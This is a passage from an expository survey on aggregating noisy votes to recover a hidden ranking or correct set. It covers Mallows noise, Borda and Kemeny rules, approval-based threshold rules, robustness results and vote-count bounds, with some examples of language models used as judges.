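Someone who has only the votes doesn't know p. Fitting p and the ranking together gives p of about 0.56 and the ranking b, c, a, which points to {b, c}. But the Mallows model fits these votes badly. With those values we would expect eight or nine voters to submit a, b, c, but 23 did.

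Elkind and Shah suggest returning every option that is most likely to be the best for at least one value of p, which avoids having to estimate p. In their simulations with five or seven options and five or seven voters, this left a single option more than 80% of the time. Here it would return only b. Applied to the top two, the same approach would return both {a, b} and {b, c}, which reflects the uncertainty about p but doesn't settle which pair to choose.

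### Why Borda scores work under heavy noise

Procaccia and colleagues prove that when p is close enough to one half, the k options with the highest Borda scores are the best choice for both of the first two goals. (If options tie on Borda score, the theorem guarantees only that the optimal choices are among the tied ones.)

The proof begins by writing φ as 1 − ε, where ε is tiny. A ranking with d disagreements then has a weight of (1 − ε)^d, which is approximately 1 − εd, so the total weight of the rankings that put option a first depends on their total number of disagreements. Among those rankings, any two other options appear in each order equally often, so the votes between them contribute the same total however the voters voted. That leaves the votes comparing a with another option, which are disagreements only if they favour the other option, since a is ranked first. The number of votes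 for a over other options is its Borda score, so the option with the highest score has the fewest disagreements and the highest probability of being best.

For the second goal, the sum runs over all rankings whose top k are a given committee. Pairs inside the committee appear in both orders equally often, and so do pairs outside it. This leaves the number of votes for members over non-members, which equals the sum of the members' Borda scores minus a constant, because each voter awards a fixed number of points for comparisons between members. So the best committee is again the k options with the highest scores.

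When the order of the list matters, pairs inside it no longer cancel. The rule for the third goal adds up the Borda scores of the options in the list, then subtracts one for each vote against the order of a pair in the list. This is the Borda count when k = 1 and the Kemeny rule when k = m, and the values of k in between give a series of rules connecting the two.

The theorem's proof covers only extremely heavy noise, with ε below 2^(−n·m(m−1)/2), where n is the number of voters. For ten voters and ten options, p must be within about 10^(−136) of one half, where no rule can do much better than a random choice. The bound is very cautious. For the 60 votes above, Borda's committee remains optimal for the second goal up to p = 0.522. This range shrinks as votes accumulate, a point that Elkind and Shah also make about the best option, so whether noise counts as heavy depends on the number of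 votes as well as their quality. With 600 votes in the same proportions, the switch to {b, c} would come at about p = 0.502.

### Hard computations and simulated voters

For other levels of noise, one could compute the optimal choice by listing every ranking, but the number of rankings grows quickly. Three options have six rankings, ten have 3,628,800 and 20 have more than 10^18. Procaccia and colleagues prove that all three goals are NP-hard for every k that leaves a choice, so no efficient general method exists unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard turns out to be easy.

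The argument uses the opposite extreme, where p is close to 1. There, a ranking with one fewer disagreement with the votes is more likely than all the rankings with more disagreements combined, so the option most likely to be best is the top of a Kemeny ranking. A fast method for finding that option could build a whole Kemeny ranking by finding the top option, removing it and repeating. Finding a Kemeny ranking was already known to be NP-hard, so finding the option most likely to be best is NP-hard too. To extend the result to larger shortlists, the argument adds enough options that every voter ranks at the top to fill all but one of the places.

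Elkind and Shah avoid the difficulty by allowing cycles in both the votes and the truth. The comparisons are then independent, and the option most likely to be best is easy to compute. In their simulations, the answers were usually close to those of the original model.

The evidence for using Borda at realistic noise levels comes mainly from simulations. Procaccia and colleagues generated votes from the Mallows model with 10 options, 10 voters and p = 0.55, and averaged the results over 10,000 runs for each k from 1 to 5. They compared Borda with the Kemeny rule, plurality voting, k-approval (one point for each option in a voter's top k) and two rules based on pairwise contests. Borda was by far the most likely to include the best option, and performed almost the same as an estimate of the optimal rule. It was also best at recovering the exact top k, while the list-scoring rule was best at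 recovering the top k in order. With p = 0.6, Borda's lead was smaller because most of the rules were already very accurate.

These results support Borda well beyond the cases the theorem covers. They also show that taking the top k from the most likely ranking can be a poor way to choose a shortlist. But the simulated voters follow the model exactly, so the results can't show how Borda would perform if voters made mistakes in a different pattern.

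### When close options are harder to compare

The model assumes that, apart from the effect of the restarts, a voter compares the best option with the second best as reliably as with the worst. This seems particularly doubtful, because most people would find the comparison with the worst easier.

Truchon (2006), in *Borda and the Maximum Likelihood Approach to Vote Aggregation*, lets a voter's accuracy depend on how far apart two options are in the true ranking. Suppose the odds of correctly ordering two options k places apart are e^(αk), for some positive α. If the odds are 3 to 2 for adjacent options, they are 9 to 4 for options two places apart. Truchon proves that the most likely full ranking is then the Borda ranking, apart from the treatment of ties, for every such α and every collection of votes.

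In the 60-vote example, each judgement about the first and last options in a candidate ranking now counts double. The ranking b, a, c scores 27 + 25 + 2 × 42 = 136, and b, c, a scores 42 + 35 + 2 × 27 = 131. The most likely ranking is now b, a, c, and the most likely top two are {a, b} at every level of noise. The argument that Kemeny's method finds the most likely ranking therefore assumes that all pairs are equally hard to compare. Truchon's result relies on an equally exact assumption, that the logarithm of the odds grows in proportion to the distance, so it doesn't show that Borda is right in general. But it does show that the choice between {a, b} and {b, c} depends on an assumption about how people make mistakes, which is hard to test from the voters' rankings of three options.

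### When voters only name k options

Ranking a long list is a lot of work, and many systems just ask each voter to name k good options. The obvious way to combine these votes is to count how many voters name each option. Procaccia and Shah ask whether counting is the best way to use the votes in *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?* (2015). They assume each voter forms a ranking according to a Mallows model and names the top k, and they look for the option most likely to be best.

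Under the Mallows model as defined above, counting approvals is exactly optimal at every p. A voter who names k options hides the order within the named group and within the rest, but these hidden orders contribute the same factor to the likelihood whatever the true ranking is. Only pairs in which the voter named one option and not the other matter. If we swap a and b in any candidate ranking that places a above b, the number of disagreements with the votes rises by a's lead over b in approvals, multiplied by one more than the number of options between them. So if more voters named a than b, every ranking with a above b is more probable than the same ranking with the two swapped.

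Procaccia and Shah use this argument for the single best option, but it works for committees too. Replacing a member with an option that has fewer approvals always makes the committee less probable, so the most-approved options are the most likely top group, whatever p is. This makes the computation trivial but loses information. If Condorcet's 60 voters had each named two options, b would have had 50 approvals and a and c would have had 35 each. The committees {a, b} and {b, c} would then be equally probable at every p.

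Counting approvals can fail if the noise depends on a different distance between rankings. One such distance is the Cayley distance, the smallest number of swaps of any two options that turns one ranking into the other. Suppose five voters name {b, c}, {b, c}, {a, d}, {a, b} and {a, c}. Options a, b and c have three approvals each, but if the probability of a vote falls with the Cayley distance, b and c are more likely to be best than a. Approval counts don't show this because they leave out which options voters named together. Procaccia and Shah found similar examples for three other distances, though in most of the cases they analysed with very high or very low noise, the option most likely to be best was still one of the most approved.

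Procaccia and Shah also studied the question using real votes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, had ranked four images by the number of dots in them, or four states of a sliding puzzle by their distance from the solution. Procaccia and Shah kept only each worker's top two and compared counting with a rule that had learned the workers' error pattern from 90% of the data. The learned rule found the best option more often, but by at most 4.5%. With four options, it had to learn only six probabilities, one for each possible pair. With ten options and ballots of five, it would have to learn 252, so a small gain in accuracy could require a lot of training data.

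## Estimating a hidden set from approval votes

When voters look for defective files, there is no hidden ranking to recover, and nobody knows beforehand how many files are defective. Allouche and colleagues model such cases with the two probabilities per voter mentioned at the start: p_i is voter i's chance of approving a correct item, and q_i the chance of approving an incorrect one. Voters are conditionally independent, and so are one voter's approvals of different items. Item j has a prior probability t_j of being correct, whatever the status of the other items. (Many real lists violate this last assumption, for example when two items can't both be correct, and a later section deals with them.)

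Two numbers per voter separate skill from readiness to approve. A reviewer with p = 0.95 and q = 0.35 is lenient, and one with p = 0.65 and q = 0.05 is strict, but both can tell good files from bad. If p_i = q_i, the voter's ballot has the same probability whatever the correct set is, so it contains no information about that set.

### From ballots to a threshold

The aim is to find the set S that is most probable given all the ballots. Take one voter and one candidate set S. Each item contributes one factor to the probability of that voter's ballot:

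- p_i if the item is in S and the voter approved it,
- 1 − p_i if it is in S and the voter did not approve it,
- q_i if it is outside S and the voter approved it,
- 1 − q_i if it is outside S and the voter did not approve it.

Now divide by the probability of the same ballot if no item is correct. Items outside S contribute the same factors to both probabilities, so they cancel. Each item in S leaves a ratio, which is p_i/q_i if the voter approved it and (1−p_i)/(1−q_i) if not. The prior adds a factor t_j/(1−t_j) for each item in S. Because the voters are independent, all these factors multiply, and taking logarithms gives the log-likelihood of S compared with that of the empty set:

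L(S) = sum over items j in S of [ log(t_j/(1−t_j)) + sum over voters who approved j of log(p_i/q_i) + sum over voters who did not approve j of log((1−p_i)/(1−q_i)) ].

To simplify this, first treat every voter as if they had not approved the item, then correct for those who had. The correction for voter i is

w_i = log(p_i/q_i) − log((1−p_i)/(1−q_i)) = log( p_i(1−q_i) / (q_i(1−p_i)) ).

The part that treats everybody as a non-approver is the same for every item. With its sign reversed, it is

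τ = sum over all voters of log((1−q_i)/(1−p_i)).

The log-likelihood is then

L(S) = sum over items j in S of (score_j − τ),

where score_j = log(t_j/(1−t_j)) + the sum of w_i over the voters who approved j.

Each item adds its own term, whatever else is in the set. The best set therefore contains every item whose score is above τ and no item whose score is below it. An item exactly at τ can go either way. (Because the formula includes the prior, the result is the most probable set after the votes, although Allouche and colleagues call it a maximum likelihood estimate.)

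If q_i = 1 − p_i for everyone and priors are even, this is the weighted majority rule of the jury theorem. Otherwise the threshold can be far from half the votes. For the nine reviewers who each mark 40% of defective files and 2% of clean ones, a majority vote finds a given defective file only 27% of the time. Each mark has weight 3.49 and τ is 4.42, so two marks are enough to list a file. This two-mark rule finds 93% of the defective files and wrongly lists 1.3% of the clean ones.

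Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* that for large groups the quorum, meaning the share of voters whose approval an item needs, must lie between q and p. As the group grows, the share approving a correct item settles near p and the share approving an incorrect one near q, so any quorum between the two separates correct items from incorrect ones. A quorum of one half meets this condition only if p is above one half and q is below it.

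For AI judges, a majority can be too low a bar. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 language models judge whether AI-written feedback on students' faulty programs was valid. Most of the judges approved over 96% of the valid feedback, but they also approved over 75% of the invalid feedback. About 92.5% of the feedback was valid. With p = 0.96, q = 0.75 and that prior, the formula requires 12 approvals out of 14, so three objections are enough to reject a piece of feedback. The paper tested different thresholds against human labels and found that four objections worked best. That rule rejected 31% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19% for a majority. The two thresholds are close, but this is only rough support for the formula, because the paper chose the threshold that best estimated the overall share of valid feedback, and the formula assumes that the judges err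 independently.

### A worked example with limits on the set's size

Allouche and colleagues illustrate the rule with ten voters who all have p = 0.7 and q = 0.4. Each approval then has weight log 3.5, or 1.25, and τ is 10 × log 2, or 6.93. There are five items. Item d has a prior probability of 0.6, and the other four have 0.5.

| Item | Approvals | Score | Above 6.93? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 11.3 | yes |
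| b | 8 | 10.0 | yes |
| c | 7 | 8.8 | yes |
| d | 5 | 6.7 | no |
| e | 5 | 6.3 | no |

The output is {a, b, c}. With an even prior, an item needs six approvals, because these voters approve incorrect items so often that five approvals out of ten is weak evidence against an item. The higher prior for d puts it ahead of e, but d would need a prior of just over 0.66 to pass the threshold.

In the example, the aggregator also knows that the correct set has between one and four members, but this doesn't affect the result because three items pass. Bounds change the output only when the number of items that pass falls outside them. If at most two items could be correct, the rule would return the two with the highest scores, {a, b}. If at least four had to be correct, it would add the highest-scoring rejected item and return {a, b, c, d}. The voters don't need to know the bounds.

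If the size k is known exactly, the rule needs no threshold and returns the k items with the highest scores. When voters are equally reliable and priors are equal, these are the k items with the most approvals, and finding them doesn't require knowing p or q, only that p is larger than q. We got the same answer for voters who name the top k of a hidden ranking under the Mallows model.

### Rare defects and unequal costs

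For the 20 files, each of the nine reviewers has p = 0.8 and q = 0.2. Each mark has weight log 16 ≈ 2.77, and τ is 9 × log 4 ≈ 12.48, the weight of 4.5 marks. With even priors, five marks out of nine are therefore enough to include a file in the estimated set.

If only one file in ten is defective, the prior adds log(1/9), or −2.20, to each score. This raises the threshold by 0.79 of a mark to 5.29, so a file now needs six marks. A file with five marks has a 31% probability of being defective, and one with six has an 88% probability. Requiring six marks instead of five lowers the share of files that the panel misjudges from 2.0% to 1.1%. But the share of defective files it misses rises from 2.0% to 8.6%, and the panel does better overall only because clean files are much more common.

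Whether that is a good trade depends on what each mistake costs. Ben-Yashar and Danziger (2014), in *When Is Voting Optimal?*, derive the cut-off for a single decision with two possible actions. Applied to a file, it is to list the file as defective when the odds of a defect, after the prior and the votes, are higher than

cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed defect.

This adds log(loss from a miss / loss from a false alarm) to every file's score. The same method works for the whole list as long as the total loss is the sum of the losses from each mistake. The table gives the number of marks, out of nine, that a file needs.

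| Share of files defective | False alarm 10 times worse | Equal costs | Miss 10 times worse | Miss 100 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

If one file in ten is defective and a missed defect is ten times worse than a false alarm, the two adjustments almost cancel and five marks are again enough. The resulting list is no longer the most probable set. It includes files that are probably clean, because checking them takes little effort.

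The analysis so far treats p and q as fixed, but reviewers who know that defects are rare may mark fewer files. Marshall and colleagues study voters who adjust optimally. Each voter gets a noisy signal of how suspicious the case is and acts if the signal passes a cut-off, which depends on the prior and on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose our reviewers work this way, and their rates of 0.8 and 0.2 come from a cut-off suited to a prior of one half. If they learn that only one file in ten is defective, the best cut-off for a reviewer working alone is higher. With that cut-off, they mark about 32% of defective files and 1.6% of clean ones. At those rates and the same one-in-ten prior, the panel needs only two marks out of nine to judge a file defective, instead of six.

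So when defects are rare, the quorum should be higher if the reviewers ignore the rarity and lower if they have already allowed for it. Setting the quorum safely requires measuring how often the reviewers mark defective files and how often they mark clean ones, as well as considering priors and the harm from each kind of error.

Even the best threshold cannot account for how confident each reviewer is, because a reviewer who is 51% sure makes the same mark as one who is 99% sure. Suppose two reviewers leave a file unmarked, each 60% confident that it is clean, and a third marks it, 99% confident that it is defective. With an even prior, the combined odds are 99/(1.5 × 1.5), or 44 to 1 in favour of a defect, but the vote is two to one against. Ben-Yashar and Danziger prove that a weighted vote with a threshold is always as good as pooling the voters' probabilities only if each voter's evidence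 has at most two possible strengths. They conclude that voting is generally an inefficient way to decide, though it is much easier for voters than reporting calibrated probabilities.

### Getting every item right

The jury theorem extends to sets. Suppose there are m items, every voter judges each item correctly with the same probability p above one half, and voters are conditionally independent. Let r be the probability that a majority of n voters is right about one item. If each voter's errors are also independent across items, the majority's errors are too, and the probability of exact recovery is

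r × r × … × r = r^m.

For nine reviewers of competence 0.8 and 20 files, this is 0.980^20, the figure of about 67% mentioned earlier. As the panel grows and the list stays the same, r tends to 1, and so does r^m.

| Reviewers | One given file right | All 20 files right | All 200 files right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 1.2% | below 0.1% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 30% | below 0.1% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 67% | 1.9% |
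| 15 | 99.6% | 92% | 43% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 98% | 82% |

Increasing the number of reviewers from nine to 21 raises accuracy on a single file by less than two percentage points, but it raises the chance of a perfect list of 20 by 31 points. Item accuracy alone therefore understates the benefit of the extra reviewers.

The same gap shows up when single AI models answer questions with several correct options. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 such questions. The best model, OpenAI's o3, chose exactly the right set 41.8% of the time, although on average 87.5% of the options it chose were correct and it found 81.2% of the correct ones. Newer benchmarks have similar results. In *TCMQA* (2026), which covers traditional Chinese medicine, the best model answered 79.5% of the single-answer questions correctly but only 55.0% of those with several answers. In *MMDM*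 (2026), which covers decision-making tasks, the best exact score on a shared group of 523 multiple-answer questions was 36.9%. Questions with several answers may also be harder in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of having to get every option right.

Knowing the size of the set greatly helps exact recovery. If the nine reviewers' manager knows that exactly four of the 20 files are defective and lists the four with the most marks, breaking ties at random, the list is exactly right about 90% of the time instead of 67%. In Allouche and colleagues' football quiz, an algorithm also did better when it used the fact that each photograph showed one or two teams. Xu and colleagues found that telling three AI models how many options were correct raised their average exact score from 33% to 54%.

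Aiming for exact recovery can also lower item accuracy. Suppose exactly one of the 20 files is defective, and the most suspicious file has a 40% chance of being it. Naming that file gives a 40% chance of a perfect answer, but a wrong guess produces two errors, a false alarm and a miss, so the average is 1.2 errors. A blank list is never perfect, but it always makes exactly one error, so its average item accuracy is higher.

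### When one reviewer's errors go together

The least plausible assumption may be that a reviewer's errors on different files are independent. It fails when a reviewer's leniency varies from one list to the next, because a reviewer who wrongly marks one clean file on a list is then more likely to wrongly mark others on it. Constant leniency causes no problem, because the reviewer's own p_i and q_i describe them completely.

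The limit in the jury theorem for sets still holds when each reviewer's errors are correlated across files, because the probability that at least one file is wrong can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for the separate files. For nine reviewers and 20 files, this sum is 20 × 0.0196, or 0.39, so the panel gets the whole list right at least 61% of the time, whatever the correlation. It gets the whole list right at most 98% of the time, because that requires getting the first file right. The figure of 67%, between these bounds, depends on the independence assumption.

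To see what leniency does, suppose each reviewer is lenient on half of the lists and strict on the other half, at random and independently of the others. When lenient, a reviewer marks 95% of defective files and 35% of clean ones. When strict, the figures are 65% and 5%. These average out at the usual 80% and 20%, so the majority is still right about any given file 98% of the time. If four files are defective, the chance that one reviewer's ballot is perfect rises from 1.2% to 4.0%, and the chance that the panel's list is perfect rises from 67% to 70%. Exact recovery becomes slightly more common because the errors bunch together. A panel with many lenient members tends to make several mistakes on the same list, which leaves more of the other lists with none. (If all nine were lenient on the same lists, exact recovery would fall to 26%, but then the voters would no longer be independent of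 one another.)

When leniency varies, five marks out of nine is no longer the best threshold. A mark from a lenient reviewer multiplies the odds of a defect by only 2.7, and one from a strict reviewer by 13. If we knew which reviewers were being lenient, we would require three marks to call a file defective when all nine were strict, and seven when all were lenient. Adjusting the threshold this way would raise exact recovery from 70% to 79%.

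AI judges also differ in leniency, and their leniency can change without warning. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average scores of the harshest and most generous models were 219 points apart, although all 12 agreed with human scores about equally well. Leniency also shifted in all five comparisons between a model and its successor, by up to 133 points. A threshold based on a judge's p and q from before such an upgrade would be wrong afterwards.

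Sunkavalli also found that when a model gives several sub-scores for an essay in one response, the sub-scores reflect a common impression of the essay, which educational researchers call a halo effect. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call halved the effect. There was no good evidence that the effect was stronger in models than in trained human graders. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests models that compare pairs of responses on several criteria, similarly found that models were generally less sensitive to trade-offs between criteria when they judged them all in one pass.

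Separate questions bring the judgements closer to the independence the model assumes, but they don't necessarily produce more sets that are entirely correct. When Xu and colleagues prompted three AI models to go through the options one by one, the options they chose were correct slightly more often, but the models also became more likely to choose too few, and their exact score fell from 33.0% to 30.5%.

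An aggregator can partly correct for leniency using the length of each ballot. In the example with four defective files, a strict reviewer marks 3.4 files on average and a lenient one 9.4, so ballot length is nearly enough to identify the reviewer's state. Allouche, Lang and Yger (2021), in *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting*, use ballot length similarly for questions with a single correct answer, where voters tick every option they think possible. They assume that q = 1 − p, so a voter facing m options ticks (m−1) − (m−2)p of them on average, and p can be estimated from the length of that voter's ballot. With six options, a voter who ticks two gets an estimate of 0.75, and one who ticks three gets 0.5, which means a weight of zero.

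They tested this on questions that asked people to identify animals, textures and languages. In all three categories, options on shorter ballots were more likely to be correct. Weighting voters by ballot length clearly beat a plain count of approvals for animals and languages, but not for textures. They note that the method would fail if many ignorant voters were confident and the experts were not. It is also harder to apply when the size of the correct set is unknown, because a reviewer who marks 12 files as defective may be lenient or careless, or there may be 12 defective files.

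## Rules that work under many kinds of noise, and how many votes they need

The threshold rule needs two probabilities for each voter, but in practice the aggregator is not given a noise model. It would be useful to know which rules find the correct set under many error patterns. Caragiannis and colleagues study this question for correct sets of known size k, so the output is always a committee of size k. Allouche and colleagues knew of no other work before their own that treats approval votes as noisy copies of a correct set.

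### A family of rules and a test for them

The rules in question all score committees. Each ballot gives every possible committee some points, which depend only on the number of items on the ballot and how many of them are in the committee. A larger overlap never earns fewer points, and the committee with the highest total wins. Three rules in this family matter most here:

- Approval counting gives a committee one point for each of its items on the ballot, so the k most approved items win.
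- The Chamberlin-Courant rule gives a committee one point if at least one of its items is on the ballot, and nothing extra for further matches.
- The modal rule gives a committee one point only if the ballot is identical to it, so the most frequent ballot of size k wins.

Caragiannis and colleagues model noise using a measure of distance between sets. They assume that ballots closer to the truth are more probable and that ballots at the same distance are equally probable, but they assume nothing about how fast the probability falls with distance. The model in which every reviewer has competence p is one example, where the distance is the number of mistakes.

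A rule is accurate in the limit if the probability that it returns the correct committee, and no other, tends to 1 as the number of votes grows. A rule is robust against a distance if it is accurate in the limit for every noise model that fits that distance.

There is a simple test for accuracy in the limit. Take the expected number of points that a committee gets from one random ballot. If the correct committee has a higher expected score than every other committee, the rule is accurate in the limit, because with many votes each committee's average score settles near its expected score. If some other committee has a higher expected score, the rule fails. (The test doesn't settle cases where the correct committee ties for the highest expected score.)

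For approval counting, the correct committee passes the test whenever every correct item is more likely to be approved than every incorrect one. This condition holds for the cautious reviewers from earlier, who mark 40% of defective files and 2% of clean ones. But no distance-based noise model fits their errors, because such models always make the perfect ballot the most probable. If four files are defective, a cautious reviewer is five times as likely to submit a blank ballot as a perfect one. The theorems below therefore exclude some quite ordinary voters, although the test still applies to them.

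### Which rules are robust

The modal rule is robust against every distance. Under this rule, a committee's expected score is the probability that a ballot matches that committee exactly, and only the correct committee is at distance zero from the truth.

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no other rule in the family is this robust. Any other rule must sometimes give credit for a partial match, and one can then construct noise for which that credit makes the rule return the wrong set. Suppose files 3, 8, 11 and 17 are defective, and almost all votes are split about evenly among {3, 8, 11, 17}, {2, 8, 11, 17} and {2}, with the first slightly more common than the others. The modal rule returns the correct set, but approval counting returns {2, 8, 11, 17} because file 2 gets about twice as many approvals as file 3.

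This noise singles out file 2 for no stated reason, and the proof depends on distances that can single out an item this way. If a distance may depend only on the sizes of the two sets and their overlap, other rules can match the modal rule. With four items and k = 2, one such rule counts approvals only on ballots that contain exactly two items. Caragiannis and colleagues leave open the general question of which rules lie between the modal rule and approval counting.

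Approval counting is robust against a distance measure exactly when the measure is majority-concentric. This means that for any correct item a, any incorrect item b and any radius, at least as many ballots within that radius of the truth contain a without b as contain b without a. The example violates this condition because one of its three common ballots contains file 3 without file 2, while two contain file 2 without file 3.

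The condition is sufficient because any noise model in which probability falls with distance is a mixture of uniform distributions over nested layers of ballots. The innermost layer contains only the perfect ballot, the next adds the ballots at the smallest positive distance, and so on outwards. When the condition holds, a gets at least as many approvals as b in every layer and strictly more in the innermost one, so a gets more approvals overall. The condition is also necessary, because if some layer violates it, a noise model that puts nearly all its probability evenly on that layer will give b more approvals than a.

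Chamberlin-Courant is the least robust of the well-known rules. Suppose half of all voters submit a perfect ballot and the rest choose at random among the other ballots. If k is at least 2, a perfect ballot gives one point both to the correct committee and to any committee with a single wrong member. Any ballot that favours the correct committee over such a committee is as likely as the same ballot with the two items on which the committees differ swapped, which favours the wrong one. The correct committee therefore wins outright at most half the time, however many people vote.

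The rule was designed for a purpose other than estimating a correct set. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2025) uses the Chamberlin-Courant score, the share of voters who approve at least one member of the chosen set, to select varied statements from an online debate. Ignoring a voter's second match makes sense if the goal is for every participant to find one statement they agree with, but it discards evidence that would help estimate a correct set.

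All these differences disappear under the usual distance measures. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that every rule in the family, apart from trivial ones that ignore the overlap, is robust against any distance that always puts a ballot strictly closer to the committee it overlaps more. Four standard distances have this property: the number of mistakes, the number of mistakes divided by the size of the two sets' union, the larger of the number of misses and the number of false alarms, and that last quantity divided by the size of the larger set.

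### What a hundred voters can do

A rule that is accurate in the limit may still need many votes to become accurate. Suppose 100 reviewers of competence 0.8 judge the 20 files, and we know that four are defective. About 1.2% of ballots are perfect, so we expect about one among the 100, and 31% of the time there is none. The modal rule finds the correct set outright only about 29% of the time. Approval counting fails less than once in 10^17 tries, because a defective file gets about 80 marks and a clean one about 20.

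Chamberlin-Courant does even worse than the modal rule, although it too is accurate in the limit here. Almost every ballot contains at least one of the four defective files, but also at least one file from each of many other committees. With 100 voters, the correct set wins outright less than once in 10,000 tries.

To find the correct set outright 95% of the time, approval counting needs 12 voters and the modal rule needs roughly 650. The proof of the expected-score test contains a number of votes that is always enough for error probability δ,

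(r² / 2μ²) × ln(2m^k / δ),

where μ is the smallest gap in expected score between the correct committee and any other, and r is the range of possible score differences from one ballot. This gives about 1,400 votes for approval counting and 268,000 for the modal rule. Both figures are far too high, but the formula does show where the difference comes from. The gap is 0.6 for approval counting and 0.011 for the modal rule, which learns nothing from a ballot with one mistake.

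So the modal rule, the most robust in theory, is a poor choice for a panel of realistic size unless the list is short or perfect ballots are common. Approval counting is less robust only to noise that favours particular wrong items, which can occur when a misleading comment draws many reviewers to one clean file. Even then, the modal rule works only if perfect ballots outnumber each popular wrong ballot.

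### How many votes are enough for a hidden set

If we don't know how many files are defective, we can take the majority on each file separately. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper tool than the Chebyshev bound used earlier, says that a majority of n conditionally independent voters of competence p is wrong about one file with probability at most

e^(−2n(p − 1/2)²).

The probability of at least one mistake in a list of m files is at most m times this. Setting that product equal to δ and solving for n gives a number of voters that guarantees exact recovery with probability at least 1 − δ:

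n ≥ ln(m/δ) / (2(p − 1/2)²).

For 20 files, competence 0.8 and δ = 0.05, the bound is ln(400)/0.18, which rounds up to 34 reviewers. For a single file it is 17. The bound also holds if a reviewer's errors on different files are correlated.

| Files in the list | p = 0.51 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,979 | 150 | 17 |
| 20 | 29,958 | 300 | 34 |
| 200 | 41,471 | 415 | 47 |
| 1,000,000 | 84,057 | 841 | 94 |

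The number of voters needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Voters' competence affects it far more, because halving the amount by which their accuracy exceeds one half quadruples the number needed.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. If errors are also independent across files, 19 reviewers are enough for 20 files (17 fall just short, at 94.96%), and seven are enough for one file. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, find the exact rate at which the error falls. For equally competent voters, each additional vote eventually multiplies the chance of a mistake by about 2√(p(1−p)), and no method can do better. The number of voters needed for a long list is then close to ln(m/δ)/I, where

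I = −ln(2√(p(1−p))).

At p = 0.8, I is 0.223, compared with 0.18 in the Hoeffding formula, so the number of voters needed falls from 34 to 27. The two formulas nearly agree for weak voters, but for excellent voters with p = 0.99, the Hoeffding formula gives more than three times as many as needed.

Gao and colleagues also show that majority voting achieves the best rate only when all voters are equally competent. If half have competence 0.9 and half 0.6, their formulas imply that a simple majority needs about 58% more voters than the optimally weighted vote to reach the same very low error rate.

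All of this assumes that every reviewer judges every file. It is cheaper to ask for votes one at a time and stop once a file's status is clear. Gu, Li and Xu (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold*, study a related problem, which is to count the correct items in a list when each answer is wrong with a fixed probability q. If k of the m items are correct and k is at most half of m, the number of questions needed is, for small δ, close to

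m × ln((k+1)/δ) / ((1 − 2q) × ln((1−q)/q)).

The logarithm now contains k, the number of correct items, instead of the length of the list. Most files are clean, and one can drop a clean file once a defect looks improbable enough. Only the k defective files could be dropped by mistake, so each decision to drop a file can carry a risk of about δ/k. With a million files, 100 of them defective, and q = 0.2, the formula gives about nine questions per file on average, compared with 94 in the table.

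### How many votes are enough for a hidden ranking

If the truth is a ranking and voters submit rankings with Mallows noise, the same argument works with pairs of options in place of files. A voter orders any given pair correctly with probability at least p, and 20 options form 190 pairs. For p = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, 46 rankings are enough for every pairwise majority to be correct, which reveals the whole ranking. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, prove that the required number grows with the logarithm of the number of options for the Kemeny rule and for every other rule that follows the pairwise majorities when they form a ranking. (The constant in their proof is four times too small, because it treats a quantity that ranges from −1 to 1 as if its range were 1. The logarithmic growth is unaffected.)

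No rule can do fundamentally better, because each ranking has m − 1 neighbours that differ from it only in the order of two adjacent options, and a few noisy votes can't rule all of them out. By this argument, every rule needs at least five votes in the example. The Kemeny rule needs the fewest votes of any rule, whatever the number of options.

Rules that use only part of each ranking can need far more votes. Under Mallows noise, the two worst options almost never come first, so plurality voting, which counts only first places, gives almost no information about their order. With 20 options and p = 0.8, plurality needs more than eight billion votes to recover the full ranking with 95% probability. The Borda count, which uses every position, needs a number of votes that grows no faster than roughly the square of the number of options.

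Approval ballots of a fixed size have a similar limitation. Caragiannis and Micha (2017) prove in *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes* that if every voter names exactly k options, the number of votes needed to recover the full ranking grows exponentially with the number of options, whatever k is. Few voters name either of the two worst options when k is small, and nearly all name both of the two best when k is large, so few ballots help to order those pairs. In the 20-option example, even 65,000 voters would not be enough for a 75% chance of getting the whole order right.

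They also found an easy remedy in asking each voter to name a different, randomly chosen number of options. Every pair of neighbours in the ranking then has some voter's cutoff between them, and the number of votes needed grows only polynomially. In simulations with 50 options, 250 voters were enough for 90% accuracy at p = 0.95, 800 at p = 0.75 and 2,250 at p = 0.6. The theoretical guarantees for the same cases required about 37,000, 120,000 and 750,000 voters.

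Fixed-size ballots are very good at finding the top k options, though bad at finding their order. Under Mallows noise with p = 0.8, a voter who names four options out of 20 picks exactly the right four 69% of the time. Fewer than 20 such voters can identify the top four with 95% probability. Even the modal rule works well here, because voters mostly make mistakes about options near the boundary between the top four and the rest.

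### Finding the top k from pairwise comparisons

Often a voter compares just two options at a time. The standard model, which goes by the names of Bradley, Terry and Luce, gives each option i a hidden score θ_i. Option i then beats option j with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j))).

Close options are therefore hard to tell apart, and finding the top k depends mostly on the gap between the scores in places k and k + 1. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026), which ranks language models from sparse comparisons, shows that if every estimated score is within ε of the true one, the estimated top k is exactly right whenever this gap is larger than 2ε. This is because errors can shrink the gap by at most 2ε, which happens when the last correct option is scored ε too low and the first incorrect one ε too high.

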